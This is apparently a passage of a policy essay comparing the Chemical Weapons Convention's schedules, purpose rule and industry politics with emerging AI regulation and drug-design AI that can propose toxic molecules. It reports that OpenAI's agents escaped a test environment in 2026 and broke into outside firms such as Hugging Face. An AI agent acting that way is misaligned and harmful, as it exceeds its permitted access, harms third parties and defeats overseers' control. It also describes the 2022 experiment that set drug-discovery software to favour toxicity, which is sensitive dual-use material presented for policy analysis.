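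Concern about reputation fits the timing better. The industry changed its position during the years of Agent Orange, Love Canal and Bhopal, when it had good reason to want people to stop associating it with poison. Occidental's refusal to make a sale in 1990 also suggests concern about reputation, since it protected no exports. The evidence is circumstantial, because executives seldom say that they have adopted a principle to improve their image. Webber told the senators that the treaty was the right thing to do and that his industry had a special responsibility to prevent the misuse of its products. He may well have meant it, since a company can hold that view and also care about its image.

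Rumsfeld explained the industry's support by saying that large firms welcome rules that hurt small ones. Two facts count against this explanation: the association of smaller manufacturers supported the treaty, and the treaty's thresholds and exemptions relieved small producers most. The explanation may still be partly true for companies like Dixie, which had more secrets to lose than makers of bulk chemicals.

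These motives would not have been enough if the treaty had threatened the companies' main business. Webber could say that his members did not make chemical weapons. They made ingredients for medicines, crop sprays and fire extinguishers, which they could continue to sell. This was partly by choice, since the industry had once sought military work and later turned some of it down. By 1997, the ban itself cost the companies almost nothing. They were arguing about paperwork, inspections and trade secrets, and had spent years negotiating terms they could accept on each.

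### AI companies' positions in 2026

AI companies have changed their public position much faster than the chemical industry did. Axios reported in March 2025 that the leading ones had gone from begging for regulation to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI proposed an international organisation with a similar purpose the following week, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

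The AI industry then had its own scandal. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

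Endorsing the statement committed them to very little. As The Decoder pointed out, it did not call for a pause. It argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no means of coordinating yet exists. The CMA made a related argument in 1997, that the treaty would hold other countries to standards the United States already met. But the chemical companies endorsed a finished text with dates, tonnages and inspection rules, and they had tested it at their own plants.

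The AI industry is also more divided than the chemical industry was. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued in late July that open-weight models help American developers and cybersecurity defenders. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing statement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

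OpenAI made the most specific commitment on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of incidents. He wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most capable systems, and not to become a policy against open-weight models. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support.

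Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Reputation may also have played a part, since the call came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins and while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Critics close to the White House gave an explanation much like Rumsfeld's, that the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported. This charge is weak against the plan Lehane described, which would exempt small developers as the treaty's thresholds exempt small chemical producers, but it would be stronger if Congress set low thresholds.

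The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September the president and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House accord. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own, whereas the OPCW would not accept a chemical company's inspection of itself by its own method.

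Members of Congress have drafted tougher rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Like the Convention, it sets thresholds. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator sells access to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would not have to report incidents that occur during structured tests, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in such a test, might not have counted. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but with a Republican in the White House, the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

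### What each industry would give up

The chemical companies could support a weapons ban without giving up any important products. AI companies may find restrictions harder to support, because a model's dangerous abilities may be part of what customers pay for. Lehane acknowledged that the capabilities that make models more useful also bring risks.

The difference matters less for the rules that OpenAI has requested. Tests, assessments and incident reports resemble the Convention's declarations and inspections. They cost money and may expose secrets, but they do not by themselves stop a company from selling anything. An AI company could therefore support them for much the same reasons the CMA supported the treaty, and it might reasonably ask for something like managed access to protect its model weights and training methods.

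Rules that restrict release would test the companies' support much harder. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Chemical companies never had to wait for the OPCW's approval before launching a product. Lehane says that OpenAI will slow or stop the release of systems it cannot make safe, and that it expects to support laws that materially raise the safety bar, but under this bill a government agency would decide what was safe enough.

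How much a company would lose also depends on the capability. Detailed help with making a nerve agent is like sarin in that it has hardly any legitimate buyers, so a company that blocks it loses little revenue, provided it can do so without also blocking ordinary chemistry. Finding flaws in software is closer to phosgene, because people who defend computer systems need the same skill as people who attack them. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased Claude model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Many companies would pay to have such flaws found in their own systems before attackers find them. The Convention let companies keep selling phosgene, though larger producers had to report what they made, and it never required the chemical industry to give up a product with that kind of legitimate demand.

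## Attacks with chemicals that were not on the lists

Chlorine has even more legitimate buyers than phosgene. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and manufacturers need it to make plastics and medicines. It is on none of the Convention's schedules, yet the Syrian air force dropped cylinders of it from helicopters during the country's civil war. Any attacker can read the schedules and choose a chemical that is not on them. Only the general purpose criterion then bans the chemical's use as a weapon, because it counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if its holder intends it as one.

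### Chlorine in Syria

In 2018 the member states instructed the OPCW to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 and has published five reports on seven attacks. The attackers used chlorine in four of them, sarin in two and sulphur mustard in one.

The first report covers three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. Syrian military aircraft dropped sarin bombs there on the 24th and the 30th, according to the findings quoted in Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime three chemical attacks Syria* (2020). On the 25th, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital, affecting at least 30 people. In the second report, the team attributed a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018 to Syrian government forces, according to The Algemeiner's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine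 Bomb on Town*. The third report covers the deadliest of the chlorine attacks, in Douma in April 2018. The OPCW (2023) concluded that a helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings there, killing 43 people. In the fourth, the team found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard in Marea in 2015.

The fifth report, published in January 2026, concerns an attack on Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016. A Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder, which landed about 300 metres from a hospital, burst and released chlorine. The OPCW (2026) identified 35 injured people by name and found that the gas had affected dozens more.

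Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so the investigators looked for its effects on the cylinder. They measured chloride in the corrosion, examined the paint for a marker of exposure to reactive chlorine, and studied damage to the brass valve, then used the results to assess whether someone could have staged the scene. They also had 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's, and they had no authority to rule that Syria had broken the Convention.

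Investigators did not name a perpetrator until more than nine years after the attack. Another OPCW team had received the remains of the cylinder in April 2017, and the OPCW (2022) reported that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon, but that team had no mandate to say who. Syria gave the investigators full access only after President Assad had fled. The cylinder, like the chlorine in it, was an ordinary industrial product, and in March 2026 the OPCW (2026) added a note to the report's table of cylinder markings to point out that industrial gas cylinders are intended for multiple uses.

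Putting chlorine on Schedule 3 would probably not have helped. Chlorine would qualify for much the same reasons as phosgene, but only producers have to declare Schedule 3 chemicals, so an air force that bought or seized a few cylinders would not have appeared in any declaration. Inspectors already visit Schedule 3 plants very rarely, and they would have had to cover chlorine works as well.

The Syrian air force also used sarin, which is on the strictest list, in the same town and the same week as chlorine. Syria had joined the Convention more than three years earlier and was supposed to have given up its nerve agents. A government willing to lie in its declaration can therefore use listed chemicals too, and Syria may have used chlorine simply because it was easy to get.

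### Novichok agents and the first change to the schedules

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty's lists. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) gives two reasons. The governments did not want to reveal how they had learned of the agents, and they feared that publicising a new class of nerve agent would help it spread. The second reason became much weaker in 2009, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the structures in a book. Even so, no state formally proposed listing the agents until 2018.

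In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had defected to Britain. The attack also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same kind of nerve agent. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack, and Russia has consistently denied involvement.

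The Novichok attack broke the Convention even though the agent was on no schedule. But because Novichok agents were unscheduled, no state had ever had to declare a laboratory or plant for making them. An OPCW team confirmed the chemical's identity in April 2018, and it was unscheduled at the time, according to the official text of the later change to the schedules, published by the Government of Canada.

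The treaty's ordinary amendment procedure is very demanding. It requires a special conference at which no member votes against the proposal, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. For the lists of chemicals, Article XV provides a simplified procedure:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it and circulate the evaluation.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, then has 90 days to recommend acceptance or rejection.
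3. If no member state objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If even one state objects, the matter goes to the annual conference of all members, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of it.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made the first proposal on 25 October 2018, to add two large families of Novichok agents, including the one to which the Salisbury agent reportedly belonged. Russia replied five weeks later with a rival proposal in five parts. Two parts covered a smaller selection from the same families, and the third covered one other Novichok agent. The fourth covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that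 some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichok agents.

In January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. In February it declined to recommend Russia's proposal, because members disagreed on whether the fifth group fitted the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, as the procedure allows, and both proposals went to the annual conference. Russia offered to merge the two texts, but the other three governments refused. In September, after the OPCW's staff had concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria, Russia dropped that group from its proposal. The conference approved both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

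Costanzi and Koblentz call this change to the schedules the first modification of the treaty, although states had relaxed the notice rule for small medical shipments of saxitoxin in 1999. It was certainly the first change to the schedules. States must have waited so long partly because they wanted to keep newer agents secret, and because the family entries already covered many variants of the older ones. After the Salisbury attack, there was no longer any point in staying silent. National rivalry then made the list longer than either side had proposed, since Russia presumably included the carbamates partly to embarrass the Americans.

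The four new entries cover many more than four chemicals. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the OPCW's 2024 reference book for declarations includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals. A state that makes any of them must now follow the Schedule 1 rules on declaration and inspection.

These duties do not apply retroactively to facilities that no longer exist. According to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began at an institute in Shikhany in the 1970s. Russia announced in April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the attack, that it would demolish the site. If the demolition finished before June 2020, Russia never had to declare the site.

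The new entries also had gaps. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that Russia's third item named one compound where it should have named a family, and that another family from Mirzayanov's book was still unlisted. That August, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reported that the OPCW's tests found a chemical with similarities to Novichok agents, including newly listed ones. The OPCW said that this chemical was not on the schedules. It is impossible to know whether the poisoner chose it for that reason, but the case shows that a close relative of a listed agent can be left off the schedules.

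### Epibatidine and the argument over toxins

Navalny recovered in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. Epibatidine is a toxin that occurs in certain South American frogs and is not on any of the Convention's schedules. Russia had attributed the death to natural causes, but the five governments considered poisoning highly likely (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). They also said they were concerned that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons (FCDO's version, *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands*).

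Russia at first partly disputed jurisdiction. Its representative in The Hague, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusation absurd and argued that epibatidine "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW" because toxins belong under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). This distinction would have greatly helped Russia, because the biological treaty has no inspectorate. In March Tarabrin suggested that someone in the West might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, and complained that nobody had explained how the samples left Russia.

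The OPCW's Director-General rejected the jurisdictional argument in a letter of 2 March. A case can fall under both treaties, and he wrote that Article II covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory. On 10 March he pointed out to the OPCW Executive Council that ricin and saxitoxin also come from living things and have long been on Schedule 1.

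That answer seems clearly right on the treaty's wording, which covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", but it doesn't settle who killed Navalny. Laboratories in the accusing countries did the analyses, whereas OPCW tests had confirmed the agents used in Salisbury and against Navalny in 2020. Tarabrin offered no evidence of tampering, but an independent test would have made his suggestion harder to defend. In October 2026 Britain supported a draft decision to create a network of laboratories to analyse such toxins, according to FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The Council unanimously backed a decision to strengthen this work, as Britain noted in November in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

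Governments acted without waiting for epibatidine to be listed. On 3 July the European Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six Russians whom it linked to the development of chemical weapons, including epibatidine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031*.

No state appears to have proposed adding epibatidine to the schedules, although it looks like a good candidate for Schedule 1. The Director-General described it as more toxic than VX, a listed nerve agent. Researchers began synthesizing it in the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. Listing it would therefore place almost no burden on industry.

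Ricin shows how much a listing might achieve. *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) recounts that Syria left a ricin plant out of its first declaration in 2013 and added it the next year, after other governments had questioned the declaration. The OPCW then verified the plant's destruction. But Syria said it had disposed of the ricin before joining the treaty, so inspectors had no stockpile to check. Syria also claimed that the work had been medical, and Crowley and Dando ask why, in that case, it had declared the plant as a weapons facility. The listing gave the OPCW a site to inspect and a contradiction to ask about, which is more than it has for epibatidine.

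### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

Some dangerous chemicals are valuable medicines, so listing them would burden hospitals and drug companies. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of drugs that act on the central nervous system. They freed most of the more than 900 hostages, but the drugs killed over 120. Russia maintains that the Convention does not regulate such uses by police, because law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

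In 2021 the annual conference of member states adopted an understanding that the treaty does not allow police to use these drugs as aerosols. Russia rejected the decision as illegitimate, so the dispute continues. The decision excluded one way of using a whole class of drugs without adding any of them to a schedule, and doctors can keep giving them to patients. Anaesthetists have no reason to release a drug into the air of an operating theatre, so the boundary is easy to recognise and hardly restricts medicine.

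### Why a list needs a purpose rule

People who think of a ban as a list may go looking for whatever is missing from it. Crowley and Dando quote a 2018 paper by scientists at India's defence research organisation and related bodies, who reasoned that the Biological Weapons Convention had banned most disease agents, so it was necessary to search stinging plants for new weapon agents "for self-defense purposes". They were mistaken. Their reasoning would have been sound under a treaty that only listed banned agents, but the biological treaty also bans agents by purpose, so a plant toxin meant as a weapon is as illegal as anthrax.

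The purpose rule also lets the lists stay short. If unlisted chemicals were legal to use as weapons, governments would have to list chlorine and probably many medicines and pesticides. Because the rule already forbids attacks with these chemicals, the negotiators could reserve the strictest controls for substances that hardly anyone sells. This helps the chemical industry at least as much as it helps the inspectors.

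The rule does little to prevent an attack that nobody knows about. A government that makes epibatidine to kill a prisoner breaks the Convention as soon as it makes the first batch, but it does not have to name the chemical in any declaration. Other governments are likely to learn of the crime only after someone has died, and in all three cases the investigation began after people had been poisoned.

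Declaring a chemical in advance does not guarantee that it won't be used as a weapon either. States must tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, although these are by definition not on the schedules. Three OPCW missions to Ukraine confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples from the battlefield. Police may hold CS legally, so declaring it raises no alarm. The OPCW's staff can set up an investigation to identify the user, as they did in Syria, only if member states decide that they should. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026, blaming Russia, and Britain called for the OPCW to identify the user independently.

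Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, describes how AI could give earlier warning by analysing large amounts of data, including sales of unusual precursors. This would move the treaty's work from a list-based towards a risk-based approach, and might catch someone assembling the ingredients for an unlisted agent. It would be less useful against chlorine, which many people buy for legitimate reasons. The OPCW's trade records are also in poor condition for the task. Software that proposes new toxic molecules could also lengthen the list of things to look for.

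### A purpose rule for AI

A law against using AI for harmful purposes would mostly ban acts that are already crimes. The Convention requires states to punish anyone who makes a chemical weapon, whether they learned how from a textbook or a chatbot. Breaking into a hospital's computers is also illegal in most countries, with or without AI.

But such a law could apply earlier. Suppose someone adapts an open-weight model to help people make poisons and then gives it away. Many countries punish conspiracy and preparation for a crime, but this person may not have joined any particular plot. A purpose rule modelled on the Convention could make the adaptation itself an offence, just as making a chemical weapon is an offence even if nobody uses it.

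Proving the purpose of an AI model would often be harder than proving the purpose of a chemical. Nobody needs a huge stock of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a model has no comparable quantity, and the same copy can help both a medicinal chemist and a poisoner. The type of model would be better evidence in a few cases. For example, a developer who had trained a model mainly on ways of poisoning people could not plausibly call it a customer service assistant. For a general model that customers use for thousands of tasks, neither quantity nor type is much evidence of intent.

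The largest addition would be a rule that binds governments. Murder was already a crime when Skripal was attacked, but Britain could not bring the two suspects it charged to trial. The Convention allowed Britain to accuse the Russian state before an international body with its own laboratories. An AI treaty could allow similar accusations against governments that use AI in forbidden ways, but governments would first have to agree on what to forbid. The Convention's members had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas many governments want AI for their armed forces and intelligence services, so they would have to forbid some uses of it while keeping others.

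A purpose rule would also fail to cover most of the harm that AI companies might cause. A chlorine manufacturer commits no offence under the Convention if a customer secretly turns its product into a weapon, and an AI company that sold a general model in good faith would be in the same position. The rule is even less suited to cases where an AI system does something that no person intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was running a test, which is a legitimate purpose. A law to prevent such accidents would have to require companies to take precautions whatever their intentions, and specify which models were dangerous enough to require them.

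## Drug-design software that proposes toxic molecules

It can be hard to specify which models are dangerous. Software for designing medicines, for example, has to predict which molecules would poison a patient so that chemists can avoid them, and the same predictions can help someone looking for a poison.

### The 2022 experiment

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins used a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. Such programs propose new molecules, predict their properties and use the predictions to steer the next round of proposals. A drug company would normally want its program to avoid toxicity, but Urbina and colleagues set theirs to favour it. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some had structures related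 to known chemical warfare agents, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of expert advisers.

Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions, some of which were surely wrong. The experiment could not show how many of the molecules a chemist could make, or how many would survive storage and release. The relatives of known agents are a reason to take the output seriously, because they suggest that the software was searching in the right area. They also make the output less surprising, because software that has learned from known toxic chemicals should be more reliable on molecules that resemble them than on new ones.

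### The work that remains after design

Sceptics reply that making and using a chemical weapon has always been harder than choosing a molecule. Anyone who wants to use a new nerve agent must obtain the ingredients and equipment, make the agent without dying, keep it stable and deliver it to the victims. The OPCW's working group agreed that such barriers had held people back in the past. It particularly emphasised tacit knowledge, the skill that chemists gain by solving problems in a laboratory and cannot easily write down.

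An attacker does not need a new molecule either. Chlorine is for sale, and chemists have been synthesizing epibatidine since the 1990s. A new agent would mainly help someone who wanted to avoid detection. Chemical detectors rely heavily on comparing a reading with a library of known substances, and the working group noted that this method is less certain for novel threats than for familiar industrial chemicals. Governments have the most to gain from a new agent, because they may want to deny responsibility and they already employ people who can do the laboratory work. But they also need the software least, since Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents decades before it existed.

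The working group expected the barriers to fall. Synthesis-planning software, which proposes the steps for making a molecule, can shorten the search for a workable method, and newer AI systems can coordinate several stages of design and evaluation with little supervision. The group based its findings on published research and 26 presentations. These sources are good evidence of what the tools do for trained chemists, but much weaker evidence of what an amateur could achieve with them.

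### Why a list cannot keep up

The first change to the schedules added four entries and took more than 19 months from the first proposal to take effect, while the software produced its 40,000 candidates in less than a day.

Faster voting would not solve this. The guidelines for Schedule 1 require delegates to consider a chemical's toxicity, its history as a weapon and its legitimate uses, but a molecule that exists only in a computer has no history, and nobody has measured its toxicity. Delegates struggled in 2019 to agree on one disputed group of chemicals, and they would find it even harder to agree on thousands of predictions. Publishing the predictions would also give poisoners a list of candidate chemicals. Western governments had a similar fear about the Novichok agents.

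According to the working group, little is publicly known even about the substances that states added to the lists in 2020, although the OPCW needs to know their properties to choose detectors and protective equipment. The group suggested using AI to predict those properties.

Many entries in the schedules already cover whole families of chemicals. Some of the molecules that the software proposed may fall within these families, so the number of unlisted candidates was probably smaller than 40,000. Listing by family also spares governments from publishing the most dangerous members by name.

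But each family has limits, and the working group estimated that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be about as lethal and still fall outside the current controls. The chemical that poisoned Navalny in 2020 was one such relative. States could widen the families, but they would then have to exempt more chemicals with legitimate uses one at a time, as they have already done for a few in Schedule 2. Widening a family also would not cover poisons with a different kind of structure, such as epibatidine, which would not fall within a family drawn around sarin.

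The lists of precursors have a similar weakness. Governments monitor certain ingredients because they know weapon makers need them. The working group warned that planning software might find ways to make an agent from ingredients that nobody monitors. This could weaken the controls even on agents that have been on Schedule 1 since the beginning. States could add the new ingredients to the lists, but some would probably be common industrial chemicals, which would be expensive to control strictly.

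### The same software in medicine

Bringing a new drug from discovery to market traditionally takes 10 to 15 years, much of it spent finding a promising molecule. The working group reported that AI has cut the early stages to as little as two or three years in some cases. Several drugs designed with AI have reached Phase II trials, which begin to test whether a drug works in patients. The group also hoped that the same methods would produce better treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons, an area where progress has been slow.

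Toxicity prediction is important in drug design because it lets companies reject harmful molecules on a computer, without making and testing them. Banning software that predicts toxicity would therefore be like banning phosgene, since either ban would take a basic tool away from a large industry to stop a few people from misusing it.

A ban on setting the software to search for toxic molecules would hinder much less legitimate work, since most drug companies want to avoid toxicity. But cancer researchers look for molecules that kill tumour cells, and pesticide makers look for molecules that kill insects. Defence laboratories may want to know which new poisons to prepare for. A workable rule would have to exempt all of them, which means asking what each user intends to do with the results.

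### What the OPCW's working group found

The OPCW set up the working group for 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 member states and included academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. They met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and the European Union and the United States paid for their work. Their March 2026 report has 120 pages and 16 recommendations, according to *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation of the report by two of the officials involved (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026).

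The group found that some vendors offer design and planning software as an online service, while others install it on a customer's own computers. Some tools are open source, so anyone can download and run them. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are.

The group drew on proposals written mainly for biology and suggested that vendors could verify a user's identity and purpose before giving access to advanced features, block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. Identity checks and blocking depend on a vendor that runs the software and can see the requests. No vendor does this when someone runs an open-source copy at home, so testing before release is the only practical safeguard for those tools.

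#### Automated laboratories

Software that designs a molecule is more worrying if a machine can also make the molecule. Cloud laboratories already sell a similar service, in which customers anywhere in the world send instructions over the internet and robots at the company's site carry out the experiment. The OPCW group cited a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, that identified 15 organisations running such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. Self-driving laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but the group expected them to spread as the equipment becomes more standardised.

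A customer of a cloud laboratory may never buy an ingredient or a piece of equipment, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. The Convention's reporting rules would probably not cover it, because the quantities would be too small.

On the other hand, a cloud laboratory is much easier to regulate than a computer program. It has an address, an owner and a stock of chemicals, and it can keep a record of every order. The owner can refuse a job, and officials can ask why a customer wanted it. According to a policy review that the working group cited, the safety and security concerns are manageable as long as particular people remain accountable and the laboratory's computers are well protected. That seems reasonable for commercial laboratories that want to stay in business, but it is less reassuring about a government that builds its own automated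 laboratory.

#### Signs of misuse

The working group recommended that the OPCW compile a list of warning signs for national authorities. The signs it suggested include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access to software for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors without a clear commercial or scientific reason. The group wanted the list updated as the technology changes, and suggested developing it in workshops with experts from member states.

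The company that runs the software could see most of these signs, but the national authority would learn of them only if the company told it. The signs also depend on context, since a toxicologist and a poisoner might type the same question. The group's wording covers work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", so the company's staff would have to judge a user's purpose from a few lines of text. In that respect the signs would work more like the general purpose criterion than like a schedule.

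#### What the group did not recommend

None of the 16 recommendations proposes legal controls on software, such as licences or bans. They do not propose changing the schedules either, although the group thought AI predictions might help identify chemicals for future amendments. It noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The organisation could still help write certification standards, and the group wanted it to keep an up-to-date list of software vendors, paying special attention to tools the public can use without checks. OPCW staff would then try to make these vendors aware of the risks and encourage better safeguards.

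Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, from training inspectors to identifying chemicals. One is to use AI to process declarations. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations use non-standard formats, some handwritten, so staff have to enter the information manually. The poor state of this data is probably one reason the OPCW struggles to explain why exporters' and importers' figures disagree. Better records would help the OPCW sooner than any rule about drug-design software.

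The group also recommended exploring AI tools that could map chemicals similar to known warfare agents and find ways to make agents from unlisted ingredients. This would resemble the 2022 experiment, but with a defensive purpose and an official sponsor. It could give the OPCW time to prepare detectors before anyone used a new agent. But the map would be just as useful to a weapon maker, so the OPCW would have to keep much of it secret, even from some member states. That secrecy would make it hard to base a public list on the map.

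Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the analysis as policy-neutral and said political considerations were for the Director-General and the member states. The lack of any proposal to control software therefore does not mean that the experts considered and rejected controls.

### How member states responded

Member states first formally discussed the finished report at the Executive Council in March 2026. According to the OPCW, the Director-General told them that it was available as a basis for discussion, but that his Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt it before he could endorse it. Eighteen delegations spoke under the agenda item on emerging technologies, one of them on behalf of the European Union. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on the item.

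The EU welcomed the findings and recommendations in its *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026). It asked for experts to monitor AI continuously and offered more money for the work, but did not ask for controls on software. India (2026) was more cautious. It took note of the recommendations and wanted member states to discuss how these would work in practice, what they would cost and how they would affect the OPCW's priorities. India also promoted a voluntary international framework for lowering the barriers to using AI, and referred to the Convention's articles on peaceful uses of chemistry.

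At the annual conference in November 2025, Kiyaei and Roul called on behalf of civil society groups for proactive measures under the treaty against threats from AI (*The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025). Any government that responds by proposing restrictions on software can expect India to object, since Article VI requires states to carry out the treaty without hampering technological development.

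### Whether the Convention covers software

A computer program is not a toxic chemical, so it cannot be a chemical weapon under Article II, and no state could add it to a schedule. But the Convention also prohibits conduct. Under Article I, states may not develop chemical weapons or assist anyone "in any way" to do something the treaty prohibits. National laws must extend these prohibitions to people and companies.

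These rules can cover the use of software. A programmer who adapts a drug-design model for people he knows are making a nerve agent is assisting them, just as he would be if he sold them glassware. A government that ran the 2022 experiment to choose its next weapon would arguably have begun to develop that weapon before making any of it. Urbina and colleagues ran the experiment to warn others, and research and protection are permitted purposes, so the law would treat the two cases differently even if the lists of molecules were identical.

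The ban on assistance is unlikely to cover a company that sells design software to the public without checking its customers. Under criminal law, a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they know about it or intend it, and a vendor who never asks what the software is for will seldom know. National parliaments could require vendors to check their customers, as they already require chemical firms to file declarations. The Convention does not require them to do so, and countries might well set different rules.

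Export controls could cover some of what remains. Governments use them to license foreign sales of sensitive goods, and they can also cover technical information. They are harder to apply to cloud laboratories, because a customer in one country can order an experiment in another and receive only data. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a paper that the OPCW group cited, warned that such services may involve transfers of both materials and technology. Officials can at least tell the laboratory's owner which chemicals and customers require a licence. Once a developer has published a design tool, officials have nobody to instruct in this way, and export laws commonly exempt information that is already public. The best time to control an open-source tool is therefore before its release, while only its developer can test it and decide whether it is too dangerous to publish.

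## Danger thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

Several AI developers have written down capability thresholds, the levels of ability that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these as "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, for example against misuse and theft of the weights. These thresholds are AI's closest equivalent to the Convention's schedules, but companies wrote most of them, and it is much harder to establish what a model can help someone do than what a substance is.

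### What the developers have listed

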